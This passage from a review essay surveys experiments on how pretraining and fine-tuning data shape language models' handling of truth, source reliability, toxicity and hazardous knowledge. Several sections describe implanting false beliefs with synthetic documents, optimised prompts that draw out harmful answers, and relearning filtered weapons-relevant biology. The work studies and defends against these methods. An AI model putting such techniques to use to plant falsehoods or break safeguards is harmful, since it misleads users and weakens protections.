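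Because of this mechanism, "truth" in this model is only the most frequent answer. If most documents had given Rome as the capital of France, "France, Rome" would cancel and "France, Paris" would leave the remainders. A network like this could detect that a document disagrees with the majority of its corpus, but not that the majority is wrong.

The toy model offers some support for the idea that contrast is necessary. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parts of the network, the truth direction emerged even if only one document in a thousand was false, but not when every document was true. They observed that a network trained only on true documents learns to ignore the first statement, because it gives no information about the second. The direction that formed without any false documents, mentioned earlier, appeared in the simplest version, where the network can't learn what to ignore.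 So a small share of false documents may help a network learn to check statements against its memory, but that share is far smaller than including everything would imply.

The same phases appeared when they trained small networks on pairs of English sentences, one type of fact at a time. They also tested Llama-3-8B, a model that was already trained. The correct last word of a factual statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations along the truth direction tended to make the correct word more likely, even after false sentences.

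This suggests that the model uses its internal representation of truth to imitate the document it is given. That could help it continue a conspiracy theorist's monologue accurately, but it is undesirable in a model that is supposed to correct the theorist. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one possible way a truth direction could form and don't expect large models to work in exactly the same way.

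Their work extends an earlier idea about recognisable types of writer. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues trained four-layer networks on arithmetic equations written by simulated agents, some more truthful than others. Only some of their corpora contained a "truthful persona", a group of agents that a network could learn to recognise as generally truthful.

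When the truthful persona was present, a probe could predict whether the network would answer truthfully, and the network gave true answers more probability when the agent was more truthful. Without that persona, the probe did worse and the results varied widely. The agents in the test had appeared in training with only some of the arithmetic operators, so the network had to apply what it had learned about an agent to new kinds of question. This is closer to judging sources than anything in Krestnikov's experiments. It also suggests that disagreement alone is not enough and that the reliable sources must have something in common that a model can recognise. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the persona account relies on true and false statements coming with different vocabulary, a clue that is absent from their own toy documents.

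### Consistent authors and an inconsistent model

Spotting inconsistency needs a different kind of test. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, asked whether a model trained on text by authors who disagree would form consistent beliefs. They invented a language that can only rank things. It has 200 names and two relations, R and S, where "a R b" means that a comes before b and "a S b" means that a comes after b.

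Betz and Richardson built 60 corpora and trained a separate model on each. The models used T5, a 2020 design that learns to fill in missing words. Each corpus contained 100,000 texts by 15 simulated authors, who shared a ranking of 5% to 75% of the items, depending on the corpus, and ranked others in their own ways. No author contradicted himself, and the texts included explicit arguments of the form "a before b, b before c, so a before c". To measure a model's degree of belief in "a R b", they hid the R and recorded the probability the model gave it.

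The models passed the easiest check, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. Passing is almost guaranteed, since the same blank must contain either R or S. They did worse on chains of statements. The probability a model assigns to a coming before c should be at least the product of the probabilities it assigns to a coming before b and b coming before c. Some models violated this rule in more than 15% of cases.

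Authors who are each consistent can together produce this result. Suppose three authors rank the items as a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three put a before b, and two put b before c, but only one puts a before c. A model that matches these frequencies will assign the statements probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The product of the first two is 4/9, which is more than 1/3. The model has averaged the authors' views one sentence at a time, and none of them would accept the resulting set of beliefs. Betz and Richardson favour this explanation, which comes from the study of voting paradoxes.

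The finding is awkward for the essay because the models still contradicted themselves after training on corpora with plenty of disagreement and many examples of valid reasoning. But Betz and Richardson had no corpus in which all the authors agreed completely, so the experiment can't show how much of the inconsistency came from disagreement and how much from the difficulty of learning logic by filling in blanks.

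They then tried to repair the models with self-training. At each of 300 steps, a model wrote continuations of prompts made from statements to which it already gave a high probability. The procedure kept well-formed sentences from the higher-scoring continuations, mixed them with sentences from the original corpus, and trained the model on the result. This is a little like a person working out what follows from their own opinions. After self-training, the models violated the ranking rule less often, and their probabilities became more consistent in other ways too.

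When a prompt stated the premises of a valid argument, the models should have given its conclusion a probability close to one, but they often still didn't. This happened mainly when a model had given the conclusion a very low probability without the premises. Adding the premises usually raised that probability, but not by enough.

In the last phase, Betz and Richardson introduced a statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that continued self-training came to accept the new statement and adjusted many related beliefs without becoming much less consistent. Two groups of models that did not self-train became badly inconsistent. One group trained on the new statement together with a record of the models' earlier beliefs, and its violations of the ranking rule more than quadrupled on the measures used. The other group trained on the new statement alone.

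Further training on the consequences of their own beliefs helped these models resolve contradictions, but training on contradictory answers alone did not. The experiment measured only whether a model's beliefs were consistent with one another, and a perfectly consistent ranking can still be wrong.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

The best support for deliberately keeping inconsistent text comes from a study of conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic corpora to find out which properties of the text lead a model to use both sources sensibly, relying on memory for facts it has learned confidently and on the prompt for less familiar ones.

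They found that this behaviour emerges only when three properties occur together, all of which data curators usually consider faults:

- Documents repeat the same information.
- Documents contradict themselves to a moderate degree.
- A few facts appear very often in the corpus, while many others are rare.

The combination of repeated facts, occasional contradictions and uneven coverage of people might matter because each feature creates part of the incentive to use both copying and memory. If a document gives someone's birthplace twice, a model can predict the second mention by copying the first. If the second mention sometimes differs, copying becomes unreliable, and the model can predict better by also using what it has memorized. But memory is useful only for people who appear often in the corpus, so training also encourages the model to rely on it more for famous people than for obscure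 ones.

Kim and colleagues report similar dynamics in the pretraining of real language models. The 2025 version of their paper, *Training Dynamics of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge Utilization in Language Models*, concludes that these apparent flaws matter for learning to choose between memory and prompt, and that developers should not treat them merely as defects to remove. This is an argument against cleaning a corpus too thoroughly. It doesn't support adding as much contradiction as possible, because contradiction helped only in moderate amounts and alongside the other two properties.

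The inconsistency in this study also occurs within single documents, rather than between sources such as a newspaper and a conspiracy forum. A model could learn when to trust its memory without learning which of two outside sources is more reliable.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found the same pattern in several finished models by having them answer a question and then showing them a document with a different, false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the false answer for 95% of the least familiar subjects and 72% of the most familiar, with familiarity measured by Wikipedia page views. Keeping its original answer helped the model here because its answers about famous subjects were more likely to be right. But familiarity is an imperfect guide to truth, and if a model had learned a popular falsehood just as firmly, the same tendency would make it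 harder for a correct document to change its answer.

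## Fine-tuning experiments on reliable and unreliable sources

To test whether a model learns to distinguish reliable from unreliable sources during training, researchers can fine-tune a pretrained model on invented sources whose records of accuracy they control. The model has not seen these sources before, so any difference in how it treats them must come from the fine-tuning. Unlike the tiny networks in the last section, a pretrained model has also learned much about the world, so researchers can ask it about real people.

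### Random strings as sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open model Pythia-2.8B on facts about 4,000 famous people. They wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. In most of the training text, they replaced the person's name with a meaningless alias, so a question about Cleopatra became "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen".

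Each short definition consisted of a tag, an alias and the name of the person the alias supposedly stood for, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings that represented two sources, one reliable and one unreliable. When a definition with the reliable tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers to questions about xyz fitted Cleopatra. When a definition with the unreliable tag linked abc to Socrates, the answers about abc fitted somebody else, perhaps a person who had lived in the UK. Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model never saw a claim next to the evidence for or against it.

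In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, without questions. These definitions used the same two tags but new aliases and people. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. A model that had learned nothing about the tags would do equally well on the aliases defined with either tag.

Pythia did better on aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people into groups. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had memorised the definitions with the unreliable tag but made less use of them when answering questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on the first set of texts changed how the model learned from the second.

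The effect required disagreement. When each tag was right half the time, the model did not distinguish between them, and it treated them more differently as their accuracy diverged. This supports part of the February essay's claim, that, as with the three newspapers, a source's reliability becomes apparent only where something contradicts the source.

The same experiment also shows that a model can rely too heavily on a source's reputation, as the model that sided with the council did in the traffic example. When definitions with the reliable tag were right 95% of the time and those with the unreliable tag only 5%, the model made more use of the reliable tag's few wrong definitions than of the unreliable tag's few right ones. It did so even though the answers in its training text contradicted those wrong definitions and supported the right ones.

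### The unexplained third tag

The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that was new to the model. If the model had come to treat the reliable tag as a sign of accuracy, it should have learned more from definitions with that tag than from definitions with the new one.

The most direct test asked questions such as "What is the name of xyz?" The model did best on aliases introduced with the unfamiliar tag, not the reliable one, although the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger than on the ordinary questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this. Perhaps the first stage taught the model to discount the unreliable tag without teaching it to favour the reliable one, but that doesn't explain why the model did worse with the reliable tag than with the unfamiliar one. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did best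 with the reliable tag.

The anomaly matters because discernment has to carry over to unfamiliar sources. A random string resembles neither known tag, so there was no right answer about how much to trust it. Still, a sceptical reader would hardly expect it to be more reliable than a source with a perfect record.

### When the effect appears

On the naming questions, the effect appeared only when both the tag and the alias came before the person's name. When the name came before the alias, the model answered very poorly whichever tag was present. This fits the reversal curse, a known weakness in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

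When the order was alias, name, tag, the effect disappeared on the naming questions and was weaker on the ordinary ones. That makes sense because a model that predicts text from left to right has to predict the name before it reaches the tag. A byline at the bottom of an article might therefore teach a model less than one at the top.

Within the Pythia family, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. The smaller models may have learned too few facts for the test to work, since a model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that a definition is wrong. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and in a second dataset about films, books and other creative works. A much smaller network, trained from scratch on lists of numbers, showed it weakly but reliably, so the effect doesn't require pretraining on ordinary language.

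One proposed mechanism concerns the direction of each training step. A gradient is the direction in weight space in which the loss on an example rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. After a small step of size η on a definition, the loss on a question about the same alias changes by approximately

−η (g_definition · g_question),

where the dot is the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without getting any better at the question.

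Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradient directions after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients for definitions and questions were already better aligned for the reliable tag. But the researchers found no such difference when they measured the distance between gradients, and it's unclear why the alignment arises. They list the lack of a conclusive explanation as the main limitation of their work.

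They also fitted probes to see whether the model's activations recorded which tag had introduced an alias. With the standard word order, the probes failed, so the model is unlikely to answer by recalling that a claim came from an unreliable source. The model seems to discount the claim as it learns it, and a model that works this way might be unable to tell a user where its answer came from.

### Two invented news outlets

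Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a simpler test on GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions without a source, each matching one of the outlets. If TechNews was 75% reliable, three quarters of these unattributed descriptions agreed with it and the rest with BusinessNews.

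The other 20 chatbots had no unattributed descriptions, only the two conflicting reports. When asked about these chatbots, GPT-3 gave the TechNews version 98% of the time when TechNews was 100% reliable, 100% of the time at 90% reliability, and 92% at 75%. At 50%, where the two outlets were equally reliable, it gave the TechNews version 60% of the time. With 20 chatbots, that is only two more than half, which could be chance. GPT-3 may also have favored TechNews because the name better fits a story about chatbots.

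A model that gave the TechNews version a probability of 75% every time and always wrote its most likely answer would score 100%. The 92% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model exaggerated the difference between the outlets.

The test was also easy, because GPT-3 only had to repeat the right description. In a related experiment, Berglund and colleagues found that acting on a description was much harder. After fine-tuning on many paraphrased descriptions of each chatbot's behavior, but no examples of that behavior, GPT-3 behaved as described only 17% of the time, up from 2% before. Early attempts to combine this task with source reliability were inconclusive.

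*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a paper on how models draw on facts from earlier training, interprets both sets of results as abduction, or inference to a hypothesis that explains the evidence. Here the hypothesis is that a source is reliable, and the evidence is the text that agrees with it. This describes the outcome well enough, but the failed probes are a reason to doubt that a model makes any such inference when it answers.

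### Newspapers, novels and bad spelling

Experiments with random tags and invented outlets show what a model can learn about a source in fine-tuning. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested which preferences a model already has from pretraining. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, subject studied and employer. For example, one version appeared in five short biographies written in the style of a newspaper, and the other in five written in the style of a novel. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both versions, then checked which one the model assigned a higher probability.

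The comparison is fair because both versions appeared equally often. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the first style won, where 50 is neutral. The last column averages the four facts other than birth date.

| Comparison | All five facts | Birth date | Other four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9 | 80.1 | 59.9 |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 56.5 |
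| Scientific report against novel | 61.8 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Social media against novel | 50.2 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 55.7 |

The model favoured formal styles over informal ones and correct spelling over poor spelling. Much of this effect came from birth dates, and the preference was modest for the other facts.

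A model might favour newspaper text because the test sentences resemble it. Li and colleagues checked this by rewriting the test sentences in the style of a novel, and the model still favoured the newspaper version 64.8% of the time. Scores for individual facts changed a lot, falling from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rising from 63.7% to 83.5% for subject studied. The overall preference looks reliable, but I wouldn't put much weight on any one cell of the table.

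Other models showed the same preference to varying degrees. Pythia-6.9B favored newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, and two Chinese models trained on translated biographies did so 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. In the Pythia family, the preference grew with model size.

### How a majority reverses the preference

Li and colleagues suspected that these preferences come from how often a source agrees with other text. Newspaper reports tend to match other text on the web, while novels are full of people and events that appear nowhere else. A model could learn to use style to predict whether a claim will appear again.

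To test this, they first attached invented newspaper names to the biographies, in two groups, A and B. For some people, they added neutral biographies that supported one group's version or the other's. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group, and the two disagreed. When the neutral biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between the groups on the people without neutral biographies. The more the neutral biographies supported group A, the more the model favoured group A's version for those people too.

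In another version, every biography cited the same paper, *Global News*, and only the volume number differed, with one group below 1,000 and the other above. The model again learned to prefer the group with more support, so it can use cues other than a source's name and do more than memorise one outlet's reputation.

Li and colleagues then applied the same method to a preference the model had learned in pretraining on a large part of the web. With no supporting biographies, the model strongly preferred newspapers to novels. A small collection of invented biographies that supported the two styles equally removed this preference, and one that supported novels nine to one reversed it.

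The people in these biographies are fictional, so the model was learning which source agrees with most other text, and that text need not be true. The supporting biographies were also rewordings of one set of facts, like copied web pages, yet the model still treated them as support. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own results, which is that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make an unreliable source look consistent.

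This is a problem for the essay's advice to include everything. A model can learn which sources to rely on from contrasting material, but what it learns depends on the balance of that material. If a developer trains on the whole web, whoever publishes the most determines that balance.

The evidence that the original preference arose in this way is indirect. Li and colleagues didn't pretrain any models, because of the cost, so they showed only that agreement can create, erase and reverse a preference during fine-tuning.

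### Apparent credibility in a newer model

GPT-3, Pythia and Llama 2 are now old models. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of credibility in a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, and its results gave much less support to the idea that models judge sources as they learn.

The researchers implanted false facts by fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents for one false fact described in various ways how professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then rewrote the documents to change how credible they looked. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations. These changes made no difference to how thoroughly the model absorbed the false fact.

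Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat on some tests. The same preference for formal text could explain this, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, and Slocum and colleagues say it is hard to know which change was responsible. The effect depended far more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the false claim clearly.

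This result doesn't contradict the experiment with random tags. In the first stage of that experiment, noticing the tags was useful because they predicted whether a claim would turn out to be correct. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, every source made the same false claim, so telling the sources apart wasn't useful. The amount of repetition may also have hidden a small effect. For the more plausible falsehoods, 10,000 documents were already enough to produce high rates of belief, so credibility could add little at 40,000.

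Even so, the 70-billion-parameter model had already been pretrained on a large and varied body of text and then post-trained. If training on such text gave models a strong tendency to weigh who is speaking, removing every named expert should have had some effect.

Telling the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles only slightly lowered its agreement with the implanted falsehood. Implanted falsehoods that contradicted basic science were less robust. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that made the same claim.

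### Naming the source during pretraining

In the fine-tuning experiments, sources were easy to identify because the researchers labelled them or gave them distinct styles. Developers could also label sources in pretraining by putting each document's web address or domain name at the top.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made an early case for this with synthetic biographies. One eighth of their training text consisted of useful biographies, each shown to the model 100 times. The rest was junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so the same person rarely appeared twice. They estimated that adding the junk cut the useful knowledge the model stored, measured in bits per parameter, by as much as a factor of 20, even though the model saw the useful biographies just as often as before.

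Adding a single special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of stored knowledge to a factor of two. With 300 exposures instead of 100, the labelled model stored as much as one trained for 100 exposures without junk. The model received no explanation of the token, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can work out which domains are rich in knowledge. They recommend adding domain names to all pretraining text.

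This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Junk data did serious damage, as supporters of selection would expect, but adding a label repaired most of it without removing any documents. The result provides little evidence about the effect of contrast, because the junk biographies were about different people and didn't contradict anything. Data also counted as "useful" only because its facts came up often, so a propaganda site that repeats the same few claims might look like a rich source of knowledge.

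Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) later tested source labels on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after training on 160 billion tokens. A model trained without the labels scored 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, but the labels also helped at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three corpora.

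The labels also let a user choose which kind of source the model imitates. The model got 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions right when they were preceded by the domain name of Fact Monster, a trivia site. It got 53.6% with the domain name of the anonymous forum 4chan and 54.7% with no label. This fits Andreas's idea that models infer who is writing, but the model wasn't judging the sources, because the user picked the better one.

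Replacing the domain names with meaningless codes worked too. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. The random tags in the fine-tuning experiments also did only this.

Other work has narrowed down which labels help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but labels for quality, topic or format did not noticeably speed up training. Apparently, giving the model a curator's verdict on a page's educational quality is less useful than showing it where the page came from.

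Some of the benefit may be unrelated to a source's reputation, however. *Beyond URLs* (2025) splits web addresses into the domain, which indicates format and quality, and the rest of the address, which usually indicates the topic. Each part helped, but neither did as well as the full address. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial grammars, labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones. This may be because a long prompt contains enough clues for the model to infer the missing label.

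Source labels are therefore a promising addition to a mixed corpus, but Gao and colleagues tested general knowledge and reasoning, not how a model chooses between two sites that disagree.

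## Pretraining on text that is usually filtered out

A source label is useful only if the labelled page stays in the corpus, and developers often delete pages before training. They commonly remove toxic (insulting, obscene or threatening) text. According to the February essay, deleting this text is a mistake because a model that has read plenty of abuse should recognise it better and avoid it more easily. Experiments provide decent support for the claim about recognition, but the claim about avoidance holds only for models that also receive some kind of correction.

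### What a toxicity filter costs

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4, a cleaned crawl of the public web. Perspective, an automatic rater, scored each page's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed every page above a chosen threshold. They then fine-tuned the models on labelled examples of offensive text and tested them on new examples.

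The strictest filter removed 39% of the text. A model trained on the remaining text scored 52% lower on tests of toxic writing than a model trained on all of C4, but also 5.2% lower on tests of identifying toxic text. When the researchers instead removed the 8% of text that Perspective rated least toxic, identification improved by 1.4% and toxic writing rose by 15.6%.

The loss in identification varied by test. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, the strictly filtered model scored 90.2 and the unfiltered one 91.1. On the hardest of the four tests, which consists of examples designed to fool classifiers, the gap was much wider, with scores of 75.6 and 84.2.

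A smaller corpus doesn't explain this, because a strict quality filter removed even more of C4, about 54%, and identification improved by 1.8%. That filter kept pages resembling Wikipedia and books, and Longpre and colleagues found that books contain an unusual amount of profanity and sexual content. Well-edited text can still be toxic, and the models trained on the quality-filtered corpus wrote more toxic text than the model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

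The researchers trained only one model per filter, so a difference as small as the 1.4% gain could be chance. The large drop on the hardest test is more convincing, and it remained after fine-tuning on labelled examples of offensive text. For this one ability, the essay may be right that later training doesn't fully make up for a gap in pretraining.

### Why a rare feature is hard to isolate

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and suggested that filtering makes a model's toxicity harder to correct. Their argument starts with how a network represents properties of text, called features. Each feature corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations. A network represents more features than this space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another.

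They measure the resulting overlap with a quantity called entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, then its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other features j.

A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. For example, if three features lie in a plane and their lines are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If instead two of the lines are 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the first two features each have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17.

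Entanglement makes it hard to edit one feature without changing others. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.94 with the direction for a harmless feature, such as informal spelling, then moving the activations one unit against the first also moves them 0.94 units against the second, so an edit meant to suppress insults will also suppress informal spelling.

Li and colleagues suspected that rare features end up more entangled, and tested this on a tiny network that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions. Each feature was a repeating sequence of symbols, and four appeared less often in training than the rest. When these four were very rare, they were more entangled than the others. As they became more common, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the average for the others.

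However, that average was still about 0.8. With N features in M dimensions, the lowest possible average is √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is √(8/44) ≈ 0.43 for this network. More data therefore brought the rare features level with the common ones, but none of them was close to cleanly separated.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters. They used C4 as the clean text and added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each of the six mixtures, with different random seeds.

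The models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text in their pretraining data rose. In this test, each model was given four worked examples and then answered yes or no to whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic.

The researchers also fitted probes to the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Each probe predicted from one head's activations whether a statement was toxic. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained on the 25% mixture than for the one trained on clean text alone (p = 0.0002). The p-value seems to come from comparing the many heads of these two models, so it gives little indication of whether new training runs would show the same difference. The best heads matter more than the average for later correction, and the 25% mixture produced more heads with very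 accurate probes.

The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly by steering, which leaves the weights unchanged. Steering selects the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their activations away from toxicity while the model writes. The researchers also tried prompting for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

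Toxicity after steering was lowest for the mixture with 10% 4chan text, so the table compares that mixture with clean text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of unfinished sentences that tend to provoke toxic endings. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise in loss shows how much steering worsens those predictions.

| Correction | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
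|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

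The model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic when both were given the same correction, whichever one was used. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model.

Some of this advantage arises because strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28. Comparing settings with similar losses is fairer. With medium steering, the 4chan model has a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

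The DPO results are stronger evidence because the two models' losses are almost the same and the 4chan model still does much better on both tests. But the 4chan data helped very little with supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers also tried 200 prompts that an automatic search had optimised to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The difference is 15 prompts, which could be due to chance.

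### How far the result extends

Because the amount of C4 data stayed fixed, models trained on more 4chan data also trained on more text overall. The total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion, an increase of 28%. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. The researchers report no equal-token comparison for toxicity detection or steering.

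Equal token counts wouldn't isolate the effect of abusive text either, because 4chan posts are also full of slang, short replies and arguments, which are less common in C4. The missing control is a model trained on the same quantity of posts from a polite forum. If that model also became better at detecting toxicity, informal language would explain part of the improvement.

The models are also weak, scoring close to the 25% that guessing gives on MMLU. The best share of 10% may not be best for a model trained on hundreds of times as much text. Li and colleagues recommend finding the right share by experiment.

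A bigger problem for the essay is that toxicity is mostly a matter of style. An abusive post can be accurate, and a toxicity filter would let polite falsehoods through, including state propaganda. The experiment did not test whether the models could tell which of two posts was reliable, notice that a post contradicted a news report, or describe the board's politics in terms its users would accept. Its corpus may well have contained plenty of contrasting material, but nobody measured the effect of the disagreement.

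### Rewriting and labelling harmful pages

Developers can rewrite a harmful page instead of keeping it as it is or deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried several options on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5. The researchers rewrote moderately harmful pages to put them in context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into short articles on why the request was wrong.

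All the models then received the same safety training, after which they refused almost all harmful requests. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
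|---|---|
| Everything, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Deleting the harmful pages made the model somewhat less safe than leaving them in. Maini and colleagues think that a model that never sees unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the improvement in safety came from text that explained the harm or showed somebody refusing to take part. General ability hardly changed, with average scores on nine standard tests between 42.7% and 43.5%.

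They also tested labelled exposure, which kept harmful passages in the corpus but inserted a special warning marker at random points. As the trained model generated text, a search procedure discarded the continuations that seemed most likely to lead to the marker. Combined with the other changes, this reduced the success rate to about 8%.

When the marker appeared only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. Maini and colleagues conclude that labels have to be present from the start. But that model had ordinary pretraining, so it probably also lacked the rewritten pages, and the timing of the marker may explain only part of the gap. They don't report results for a model with the markers but none of the other changes.

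The 4chan study also tested labels, which did not clearly beat unlabelled exposure when both relied on prompting. Li and colleagues compared their models with two older schemes, one that attaches a toxicity score to each training text and another that states in words whether the text is toxic. In both schemes, a prompt then asks the model for non-toxic text. Toxicity on ToxiGen was 22.0 and 19.0 under these schemes, lower than the 29.1 of the 10% mixture with an ordinary prompt. On RealToxicityPrompts, the labelled models were more toxic, at 28.3 and 30.1 against 24.8.

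### Removing knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had much more success with deletion in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to keep models from learning biology that might help somebody make a weapon, and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed any document with at least two keywords from a list, about 8% of the main corpus.

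On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject, but about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated questions. When the researchers tried to teach the subject back with 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training.

The filtered models still answered questions well about a paper on the excluded subject when they were given its abstract. A model can therefore use a document on a subject that its developers kept out of training. But it would have little knowledge to check the document against, so it would have trouble noticing an error unless another document in the prompt exposed it.

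O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false text, expecting that a model trained on wrong biology would be even harder to teach the correct biology later. They used another model to rewrite the papers from the re-teaching test in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert would miss and one with drastic changes, and mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of pretraining. Adding these papers worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the knowledge it was supposed to suppress.

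They suspect that the false papers taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary to guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, and that rewriting each paper separately failed to produce a coherent false belief. The second suspicion fits the experiments of Krestnikov and of Slocum and colleagues, in which models adopted falsehoods when these were consistent with one another.

### Stories about misbehaving machines

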